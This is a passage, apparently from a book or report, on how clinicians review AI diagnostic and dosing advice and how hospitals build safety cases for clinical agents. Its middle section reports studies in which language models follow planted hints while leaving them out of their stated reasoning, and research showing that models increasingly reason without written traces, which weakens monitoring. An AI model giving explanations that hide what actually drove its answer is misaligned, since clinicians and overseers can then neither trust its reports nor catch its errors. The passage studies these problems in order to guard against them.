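In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. All received a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and half also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The clinicians worked in 13 states and were right 73% of the time without help, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary.

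A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not restore it. One of these models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age, outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

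The fault was therefore visible on the screen, but to correct for it, a clinician had to notice that the colour was in the wrong place, understand that the model had based its diagnosis on the coloured area, and discount that diagnosis. A written warning that the model had relied mainly on age might have worked better, but the software could give one only if somebody had already identified the bias.

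Another 2023 experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used the AI Clinician's sepsis doses. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 written cases under four conditions: with no advice, with other doctors' doses, with the AI's dose, and with the AI's dose plus scores for the features that most influenced it. The AI's dose alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors chose without advice, compared with 85 mL an hour when the scores were included. The vasopressor shift was the same with and without the scores.

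The doctors rated the explanations at about two out of five for usefulness, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Some said the listed features made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers because a learned policy may be valuable for using patterns that doctors don't recognise, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern will look wrong to them. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors and couldn't show whether feature scores helped them reject bad doses.

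The same group tested that in a simulated ward, and published the results in 2025 in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. The doctor chose doses, saw the supposed AI's doses, and said whether to stop them if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had made two of the six recommendations unsafe. The AI's screen offered four explanations:

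- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most influential features
- the three most influential cases from the training data

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Gaze recordings from 19 of the doctors give little support to the hope that explanations would help doctors reject unsafe advice by giving them context. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe this hope in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. When the recommendation was unsafe, doctors looked more at the AI's screen but not more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or the monitor. They had already chosen their own doses, so they may simply have noticed how far the AI's doses were from theirs.

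The 83% is encouraging, but it is probably higher than it would be on a real ward, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure. The simulation also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many of the unsafe doses doctors would have stopped anyway.

Newer evidence from imaging supports the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

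Some studies favour explanations, but the result can depend on which cases are tested. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to accept any advice would do well in such a test but could be dangerous in use.

One way to test whether clinicians use an explanation is to corrupt it without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the feature scores so that each score belonged to the wrong feature. If scrambled scores reassure clinicians as much as real ones do, the clinicians aren't using the scores to judge the dose.

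### Trust in an agent's reasoning

Language-model agents can explain a choice more fully than a heat map can, by showing a trace of their reasoning and the tools they used. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested how physicians respond to such traces. They ran OpenAI's o3 model on 315 cases with images, mostly from exams and textbooks, once with tools such as literature search and calculators and once without. Three American physicians compared the two traces for each case without knowing which was which. They preferred the tool-using agent's trace in 84.1% of all cases and in 103 of the 115 treatment cases (89.6%).

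The agent answered 110 of the 315 cases (34.9%) correctly. The physicians preferred its trace in 265 cases, so at least 155 of the traces they preferred ended in a wrong answer.

The physicians also ranked the final answers from the agent, the same model without tools, and the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the agent's answer first in 154 cases, and 49 of those answers (32%) were wrong. This percentage may overstate their reliance on wrong answers, because they had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong.

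Seeing the agent's tool use seems to have helped physicians mainly to recognize correct answers. They ranked the agent's correct answers below first place in 5 of 110 cases, compared with 37 of 70 for the model without tools. But they ranked wrong answers first at similar rates, 24% for the agent and 27% for the model without tools. Because physicians ranked the answers against each other, some of the improvement may reflect weaker competing answers.

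The physicians' reasons suggest why preference is a poor guide to error detection. They most often trusted the agent because it cited literature or guidelines (119 of the 265 cases). But a citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it, and about a quarter of the citations from the cancer agent Ahn described did not match the statements they were meant to support. Of the 50 traces physicians rejected, 21 went in circles or were too long and 15 misapplied the evidence, so a short, tidy trace could avoid the most common complaint and still lead to the wrong drug.

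Other measures of opinion have the same weakness. In a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians, Kahn, Perer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations generally raised confidence in AI advice on sepsis, which helps only when the advice is good. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that ratings of trust and acceptance can't show whether users return to the original evidence when an output needs scrutiny. To learn whether a trace helps clinicians catch errors, researchers have to show them wrong plans with and without the trace and count how many they reject in each case.

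### Whether the written reasons produced the plan

A trace may also misrepresent how the agent chose its plan. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, since a model can reach the right answer and give reasons that played no part in it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but fails with a patient whose ECG points to another cause. The paper tested models on 150 exam questions and found that models can answer consistently, and agree with each other, while giving reasons made up afterwards. Asking a second model whether it agrees is therefore a weak check of faithfulness.

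Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They recorded each model's answer and reasoning, then blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the stated steps did not determine it.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so a model that used all of them would keep its answer after losing one. Deletions also spoiled more answers than they corrected, lowering overall accuracy by one to five percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compare the rate of improvement among the few questions the models first got wrong with the rate of harm among the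 many they first got right.

Their test with hints is more convincing. They added a line to the question saying that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Something similar could happen in a clinic if a referral letter suggests the wrong diagnosis. The agent may adopt the suggestion and justify it from the patient's symptoms, and the reviewer would believe the agent had reached the diagnosis independently.

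Researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests. A reply cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The stated reasons may also have influenced the answer, even if they are incomplete. But an omitted reason may be the one that would have made a clinician doubt the plan.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), researchers changed clinically important words, for example replacing "acute" with "chronic". In about 73% of the edits designed to change the meaning, the model's reasoning did not reflect the edit and its answer stayed the same. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) finds that medicine still lacks a standard way to score faithfulness in free-text answers over time, which a care plan revised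 over several visits would need.

Newer models may make the problem worse because they depend less on writing their reasoning down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could only manage problems that would take at most about six minutes.

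Other estimates show a similar jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a human about three minutes with 50% reliability, and that this time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, 15 minutes would have been more than two years away. A few months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure for the new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models reason better without writing, so the trend is likely to continue as models improve.

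Choosing a second blood-pressure drug takes a doctor only a few minutes. If a model can do that much work without writing anything, it may have chosen the drug before it wrote the explanation under its plan. The results from mathematics don't show that models hide their reasoning about patients, and medicine is a different task.

Clinicians should therefore check each statement in the agent's written reasoning against the record. The hospital's own software can provide better evidence of what the agent did by logging every document the agent opened, search it ran and value it sent to a calculator. The model doesn't write this log, so it can't leave out or invent an entry. But the log won't show how the agent used what it read. Yan and colleagues note that it remains unclear why and when an agent calls a tool, and that models newer than o3 hide their traces from users. A hospital should therefore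 not rely on the model's developer to provide traces.

### Validation or explanation

Given these results, some argue that hospitals should ask for proof that an agent works and worry less about its reasons. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, covering the decision it changes, the patients studied, what it predicts, what it was compared with, the outcomes, the consequences of errors, and who is accountable. None of them is about whether the tool can explain a recommendation. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. A persuasive explanation can also do harm by making a wrong plan more credible.

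Others reply that a clinician can't take responsibility for a plan she doesn't understand. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* argues that a reviewer must be able to trust the reasoning as well as the answer. A trial shows how an agent performs on average, but the clinician has to decide about one patient, who may differ from everyone in the trial. She may also have to justify the plan to that patient or to a court.

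*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls the resulting problem a "mysterious oracle dilemma". An agent's unusual recommendations may improve outcomes on average but still be wrong for some patients, and without context the clinician can't tell which. Suppose an agent and a clinician disagree about 100 patients and the agent is right about 80 of them. The clinician makes 20 wrong decisions if she always accepts the agent's plan and 80 if she always overrides it. If she stops 83% of the wrong plans and 29% of the right ones, which were the rates for unsafe and safe doses in the simulation, she makes about 27 wrong decisions, mostly by rejecting good plans.

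The clinician's judgement could still be worth having, because preventing one lethal dose matters more than making several other doses slightly worse. But the example shows that settling the dispute for a particular agent requires knowing whether an explanation helps clinicians tell its wrong plans from its right ones. A hospital can test this by planting errors in some plans, randomly showing or hiding the explanation, and comparing how many bad plans reviewers catch and how many good ones they spoil. If the explanation changes neither rate, it adds reading time without improving the review.

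The two sides also mean different things by "explanation". A doctor can't say exactly how lithium works, but she can say she prescribed it for a patient because he has bipolar disorder, his kidneys are healthy and an earlier drug failed. A clinician who signs an agent's plan needs this second kind of explanation, and she can check it without knowing how the model works. American device law also includes a test of whether clinicians can independently review the basis for advice.

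The right balance between validation and explanation depends on the agent's authority. When the agent acts alone, nobody reads an explanation in time to prevent harm, so validation has to justify the action, and the explanation helps mainly in later investigation. Validation is still necessary when a clinician must approve the plan, but she also needs to see the patient's facts, the rejected options and the rule that connects them to the plan.

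### Explaining a revised plan

When an agent revises a plan, the clinician has usually reviewed most of it already. She needs to know what changed, which fact caused the change, and what would reverse it. The table shows this for the woman whose potassium rose after she started a higher dose of ramipril, and for a case from Yan and colleagues. In the second case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a heart rate of 194, and the agent first chose adenosine, the standard drug. After checking her history and searching the guidelines, it found that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways in asthma and switched to verapamil, the correct answer.

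| | High potassium | Fast heart rate with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The agent no longer recommends ramipril 10 mg and proposes amlodipine | Verapamil replaces adenosine |
| Which fact caused it | Potassium of 5.8 mmol/L on day seven, up from 4.9 | Poorly controlled asthma, in her history from the start |
| What would reverse it | A repeat result of 5.5 or below | Evidence that she doesn't have asthma |

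The screen should also show whether the fact is new, corrected or previously overlooked. The potassium result was new, so it is no reason to doubt the original plan. The asthma was already in the notes when the agent chose adenosine, so a reviewer who learns that the agent nearly missed it has reason to check the rest of the history.

The screen should list both the conditions that would restore the old plan and those that would make the new one unsafe, because they are different. The new plan uses verapamil, which lowers blood pressure, and this patient's was only 104/70. If it fell further, verapamil might become dangerous, but adenosine, the old plan, would be no safer than before.

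With an encoded plan, the software can find what would reverse a decision by changing one fact at a time and recalculating. A language model's explanation of why its plan changed may be unfaithful, so the software should test the explanation in the same way. It could run the case ten times with the asthma in the record and ten times without. If the model chooses verapamil nine times in the first set and once in the second, the asthma almost certainly made the difference. The first set is necessary because a model's plan can vary between runs of the same case. If two facts would each have been enough to change the plan, removing one will have no effect, so the software has to remove both.

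Some evidence suggests that people find this form of explanation helpful. In the most rigorous experiment in the imaging review, 118 participants said they understood and trusted explanations that showed what would change the result more than they did two kinds of feature scores. The participants weren't clinicians, and the experiment measured only their opinions, so it doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors.

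The agent can also monitor for the reversing condition. If the repeat potassium comes back at 4.8, the first sample was probably damaged, and the reason for changing the plan no longer applies. The agent should then reopen the decision and send it to the clinician who approved the change, with the new result at the top.

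## Building the safety case before deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. Before a hospital deploys an agent, it may already have a list of hazards, a measured rate at which its reviewers catch errors, and test results from the developer. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence shows that the agent is safe enough for the hospital's own patients.

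### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent halts whenever potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L". The evidence might be that testers fed it 500 records with high potassium and it halted every time. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the check is ordinary code that runs outside the language model and reads the value directly from the laboratory system, so it should treat a real patient's 5.9 the same way it treated a test patient's. Writing the argument down exposes what it assumes, which here is that the result arrives. If the connection to the laboratory drops one result in a thousand, the 500 tests don't show what the agent does for the patients whose results are lost.

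For an agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs, the top claim might read as follows:

> In this hospital's clinics, version 3 of the agent proposes drug changes for adults with an established diagnosis who measure their blood pressure at home. When a clinician approves each change, these patients suffer no more serious harm than under current care.

Almost every phrase limits the claim, which doesn't cover version 4, another hospital, or changes the agent makes alone. The comparison with current care is needed to judge how much evidence is enough. The table sketches four sub-claims that would together support the top claim.

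| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Few of the proposed plans are bad | A panel's ratings of 1,000 plans, and of clinicians' own plans for the same patients; results on deliberately dangerous cases | The 1,000 patients include few with several diseases |
| The hard stops halt the agent in every listed condition | Automated tests of each stop, including tests with data feeds cut off | Facts that nobody recorded, such as a pregnancy |
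| Clinicians fix most bad plans and spoil few good ones | Results on planted faults and on known good plans, at the staffing the hospital will actually provide | Attention may fade after months of sound plans |
| The hospital notices new harm in time to act | Drills that measure how long staff take to spot a known fault and suspend the agent; follow-up of falls and kidney injuries | Patients who go to another hospital |

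Festor and colleagues built a small safety case for the AI Clinician. For each sepsis hazard, their table lists the change they made to the model, the evidence that it helped, and the remaining uncertainties, such as the lack of a clear threshold for low blood pressure. They call the approach necessary but not sufficient, and describe the original system as a proof of concept that they never intended for use as it was.

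The claim about clinicians is the weakest part of the blood-pressure case. A program can rerun the tests of the hard stops every night, but the clinicians' catch rate describes only the people who were measured, in the month they were measured. The developer and the hospital are also most tempted to rely on this claim, because "a clinician checks every plan" seems to answer almost any doubt about the software.

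Another weakness is that the four sub-claims can fail for the same reason, so multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk. Suppose 4% of plans are bad, the hard stops halt half of those, and clinicians miss 40% of the rest. If these checks fail independently, 0.8% of all plans are bad and get through. But an agent may copy last year's potassium from a letter and present it as new, and a hard stop and a reviewer who rely on that value will both accept it. If a quarter of the bad plans have a cause like this and all of them get through, the share doubles to 1.6%. The safety case therefore needs evidence about shared causes, such as evidence that the hard stop never takes a value from the agent's own summary.

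*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) widens the method that the same University of York group developed in AMLAS. It starts from the whole system in its setting instead of from the learned component, and extends the argument to general-purpose models. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means that the case covers safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity. For the blood-pressure agent, this could add a sub-claim that the plans are as good for patients who need an interpreter as for other patients, because a low average error rate can hide a high one in a small group. The framework gives developers a structure, but it doesn't define how much harm is acceptable or supply missing evidence.

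### DCB0129 and DCB0160

The NHS in England has had standards for clinical safety cases since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

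NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents it expects from a manufacturer. A risk management plan sets out how the manufacturer will rate risks and which it will accept. The hazard log is a running record of each hazard, its causes, the controls against it, and how severe and likely the harm still is with those controls in place. The clinical safety case report presents the argument, based on the log, that a particular version is safe enough to release.

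One entry in the blood-pressure agent's log might be "agent raises ramipril on an out-of-date potassium result". The manufacturer can make the software reject results more than three months old, but only the hospital can make sure that somebody reads the blood test on day seven. This is why there are two standards. The hospital starts from the manufacturer's report, adds its own hazards, such as low weekend staffing, and keeps its own log and safety case with its own safety officer.

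Responsibility for showing that clinician review works can be lost when a manufacturer hands a system over to a hospital. The manufacturer may record "clinician checks the plan" as a control and rate the remaining risk as low. The hospital may then rely on that rating and give its clinicians one minute per plan. Both logs are complete, but neither organisation has measured whether clinicians catch errors. A manufacturer that counts review as a control should state the catch rate and review time it assumed, so that the hospital can test whether its own clinicians match them.

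The legal force of the standards is less clear than official guidance suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". But the current versions date from 2018, and health bodies only have to "have regard to" them, which leaves some room to depart from a standard for good reason. Parliament has since strengthened the duty for information standards, which became "must comply" in July 2025 and since February 2026 can apply to IT providers as well as health bodies. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

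NHS England is revising the standards, which it accepts don't adequately address the risks of AI. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* announced a consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, after which NHS England planned to publish a response and its proposed approach. In 2025 it ran 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory and named AI governance among the gaps. Participants also thought enforcement was too weak. A hospital buying an agent now can meet the 2018 standards and still have no official guidance on, for example, what to do when the supplier replaces the language model.

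### What each kind of test can show

Fan and colleagues found that research on medical agents relies mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. Developers are right to start with these tests because they are cheap and put no patient at risk, but it is a mistake to use them to support claims that need a different kind of evidence.

A developer can run thousands of exam-style benchmark questions overnight and compare two versions of a model on the same material. The results can show whether a model correctly identifies that stopping clonidine suddenly is dangerous. But a benchmark question supplies the relevant facts, while in a clinic the agent has to find out that the patient takes clonidine. Public questions and their answers may also have been in the model's training data.

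**Simulated patients.** In a simulation, the agent has to gather information by questioning the patient. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which a language model plays the patient, allowed each model or physician 20 questions or measurements before a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, was right 62% of the time, and three human physicians were right 54% of the time. The margin on the physicians' score was plus or minus 28.5 percentage points, so doctors in general could be far better or far worse than the model. Human comparison groups this small are common, and they can't support a claim in a safety case that an agent is "no worse than doctors".

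The best-known simulation result comes from Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which runs several AI agents that deliberate like a panel of doctors. The researchers tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they had turned into step-by-step exercises. The participant, human or machine, starts with a short description of the patient, decides which questions to ask and which tests to order, and chooses when to commit to a diagnosis. Every test adds to an estimated bill. In the main result, published in *Science* on 22 October and reported in Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more ordinary emergency cases, the corresponding figures in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical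 Superintelligence* (2026) are 80% and 47%.

So the lead shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33 on more typical cases, and most of a clinic's patients are more ordinary still. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send a patient this puzzling to specialists who confer. Working conditions seem to matter a great deal. In the version of the study Microsoft released in 2025, physicians without reference materials got only about 20% right, though the two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways.

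The journal publishes its cases because their diagnoses are interesting, so a test made up of them can't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold, or how many needless scans it would order for healthy people. Microsoft's system also only had to diagnose the disease, not treat it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. In a safety case for a diagnostic agent, the result would be good evidence that the agent gathers information sensibly, but it would add almost nothing to the blood-pressure case.

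Real records are messier than published cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which Boston researchers tested an OpenAI model on the records of past emergency patients, among other tests. In one case, the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, explained the patient's illness. Overall, it matched and often outperformed doctors.

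Replaying a record becomes harder when the agent may choose its own tests. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes MIRA, an agent that worked through hospital cases from the MIMIC-IV database and competed with ten physicians under the same conditions. The reference data include the laboratory tests and scans that the hospital's doctors requested in the first 24 hours, but a record can't supply the result of a scan that nobody ordered. As with the AI Clinician's doses, developers can learn less from old records as an agent departs further from what doctors did.

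In silent running, the agent works on live cases while its output stays hidden from those giving care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound scans of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts whether an obstruction is causing the swelling. The model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed case above an unobstructed one. The AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running on new patients.

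The team traced the failure to a change in the format of the images and to differences between the old and new patients in age and in which kidney was obstructed. After corrections, the AUC on two further sets of silent cases was between 0.85 and 0.91. Nobody had acted on the useless predictions in the meantime. If the hospital had gone straight from the development result to clinical use, its doctors would have received predictions no better than chance from a model presented as highly accurate.

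The model made a single prediction, which is easier to test silently than an agent's plan. In a silent test, the blood-pressure agent can read records and draft dose changes, but it can't message patients to ask whether they take their tablets. If its plan differs from the clinician's, the patient follows the clinician's plan, and we can only guess what the agent would have done at the next visit. Silent testing also can't show how well reviewers work, because they see no plans to accept or reject. It does measure how often the agent agrees with clinicians who haven't seen its plan. A panel should examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, in case the agent and clinician were both wrong.

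Before they begin, researchers need to decide what happens if the hidden output contains an urgent warning that the clinicians have missed. Someone outside the care team should see such warnings and have permission to alert the clinicians.

During supervised use, clinicians see the agent's plans and patients receive some of them. This is the first chance to learn how real reviewers behave and how patients respond to the agent. But, as in the AMIE clinic study in Boston, the results are poor evidence of what the agent would do alone.

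The reporting standard for studies at this stage is DECIDE-AI, which an international group of experts published in 2022. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it describe how they selected and trained the users, how closely users followed the advice, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and whether they changed the system during the study. Such changes matter for a safety case because a study whose agent was modified partway through is in effect two shorter studies of different versions. CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers their protocols.

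**Randomised trials.** Only a randomised trial can show with much confidence whether the agent, its reviewers and the clinic together cause better or worse outcomes than usual care. PHTI's workshop participants also wanted evidence about the whole workflow, not just the model. But most trials can't detect rare harms. The AI Consult trial in Kenya couldn't even establish whether the tool reduced treatment failures, which are much more common than deaths from a wrong dose.

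A trial also takes so long that the model may be obsolete when the results arrive. Participants at PHTI's workshop pointed out that it may be infeasible to run one for every model, let alone every version. They discussed matching the evidence to the agent's authority, with retrospective review for tools that only assist and prospective monitoring with explicit safety limits for tools that start treatment themselves. This is sensible, but monitoring begins only after the agent has started treating people, so the initial deployment needs some other justification.

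### How much a clean record proves

Developers often report that no patient came to harm, but how reassuring this is depends on the number of patients. If each case carries a probability *p* of harm, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the highest *p* that would still produce no harm at least 5% of the time, which is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this bound is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

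None of the 100 conversations in the Boston study was stopped for safety, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases with no such event. At the pace of the Boston clinic's urgent visits, that would take more than a decade. If one harm occurs, the upper bound on the rate after *n* cases rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 47,000 cases.

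These figures are optimistic because they rely on someone noticing every harm and on cases being independent. If follow-up detects only half of the harms, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Cases may also be related, since 30,000 dose proposals might come from 2,000 patients, each of whom the agent assesses 15 times. If a record omits a patient's allergy, the omission affects all 15 assessments, so for faults of that kind the effective sample size is closer to 2,000 than to 30,000.

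Comparing the agent with current care can reduce the number of test cases needed. If one patient in 200 currently faints and falls after a dose change, 600 changes by the agent without such a fall would show that it is probably no worse on this measure. For deaths, where the current rate may be one in many thousands, no feasible number of random cases would be enough.

Testers have to fill this gap with chosen cases. Suppose one patient in 500 takes clonidine. A random sample of 3,000 contains about six such patients, and even if the agent handles all six correctly, it could still be mishandling up to 39% of patients on clonidine (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). Testers can instead write 300 clonidine cases, covering missed renewals, conflicting medicine lists and patients who want to stop. If the agent passes all 300, the upper bound falls from 39% to 1%. Because only one patient in 500 takes the drug,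 the risk from mishandled clonidine is then below about one in 50,000 across all patients. Showing the same through random testing would take 150,000 cases without a failure.

The calculation is only as reliable as the 300 cases, and real patients may be confusing in ways that the writers didn't imagine. A developer who adjusts the agent until it passes must also write new cases to get a meaningful result. Random cases can reveal hazards that nobody has thought of, which chosen cases can't. When a random case reveals a new kind of failure, testers should write a batch of cases about it. They should report the results for chosen and random cases separately, because failing 10% of the cases designed to break the agent doesn't mean it will fail 10% of patients, and an agent that passes 99.9% of random cases may still fail every patient on clonidine.

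### When the model changes

The top claim for the blood-pressure agent refers to version 3. When the developer releases version 4, part of the evidence no longer applies, and how much depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying language model | Plan quality; results on chosen cases; reviewers' catch rate, because the mistakes and the style of writing are different | Tests of the hard stops and the closed list, which run outside the model |
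| A new drug on the closed list | Plan quality for every patient who could receive it; the panel's check of drug combinations | Results for patients who can't receive it |
| A potassium stop at 5.3 instead of 5.5 | Tests of that stop; the estimate of how many cases reach clinicians | Quality of the plans below 5.3 |
| A new laboratory system at the hospital | Tests of the data feeds and of every stop that uses them | The model's results on stored cases |

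The last row involves no change to the agent, which is why the hospital needs its own safety case. The change in the first row is the most expensive, and it can happen without the hospital's knowledge if the agent calls a model on a supplier's servers. The contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to notify the hospital of any change.

When a new model replaces an old one, the old model's event-free cases count for less, but some of that evidence may still apply. The developer can run both versions on 10,000 stored cases. If they propose the same action in 9,600, the old record is still some evidence about those cases. Clinicians then need to examine only the 400 cases where the plans differ, which takes about 27 hours at four minutes each, instead of 667 hours for all 10,000. A language model's plan can vary between runs, so the developer should run each version several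 times before treating a plan as unchanged.

American law lets a developer agree some changes with the regulator in advance. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise a device together with a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can release a modification without a new submission if it is in the plan and passes the agreed tests. If it fails, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan goes through the usual process and may need a new submission. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider has specified at the first conformity assessment don't trigger a new one.

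For the blood-pressure agent, the plan might allow a new model for reading patients' messages if it is at least as accurate as the old one on 2,000 stored messages, passes all 300 clonidine cases and completes two weeks of silent running. The plan would not allow the agent to begin changing doses without approval, because that would change the product's purpose. Setting the pass marks beforehand also makes it harder for a developer facing a launch date to argue that a result of 97% is enough when the plan requires 98%.

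PHTI's workshop discussed a further step, "principles-based validation", in which a developer would show once that its method of adjusting doses meets a principle such as safe medication adjustment. Developers would then only have to show that later products conform to that method, and they could update the underlying model without a full resubmission. This could work for an encoded plan, because anyone can check that the rules are the same. But nobody can inspect a language model to see whether its method is unchanged after an update, so the developer would have to test the new version's behaviour again. PHTI notes that some stakeholders still want much wider use of evidence from randomised trials.

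### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued since at least 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away the rest. The people who write the case usually work for the company selling the product. Hospital staff may then stop asking questions because the document is long and orderly.

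The standard example is the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the work on it was badly flawed. He found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. A hospital whose agent has handled 5,000 cases without trouble could easily make the same assumption, although by the rule of three the agent's true rate of harm could be as high as one in 1,700.

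Defenders of safety cases reply that independent challenge is the remedy for this bias. Someone who gains nothing from the launch tries to show that the top claim is false, and the developer must answer each objection with evidence, narrow the claim or record the objection as unresolved. This seems a good remedy, since an explicit argument is easier to challenge than a folder of test results. But it works only if the challenger has the means to test the product and the power to delay its launch. Haddon-Cave's review also criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, who had signed off work without checking it properly.

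The English standards provide some independent scrutiny of the safety case, though not always enough. The manufacturer's own clinical safety officer is not independent. Products that go through NHS England's full assessment need a release authority from its Clinical Safety Group, which first reviews the evidence. For other products, the hospital's safety officer may be the first outsider to read the case, and a report of the manufacturer's conclusions gives them little to check. The officer should also have the raw test results and a test copy of the agent. In an afternoon, they could put last year's potassium result into a letter with today's date and see whether it gets past the agent, the hard stop and a reviewing colleague.

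## Reducing review in stages after deployment

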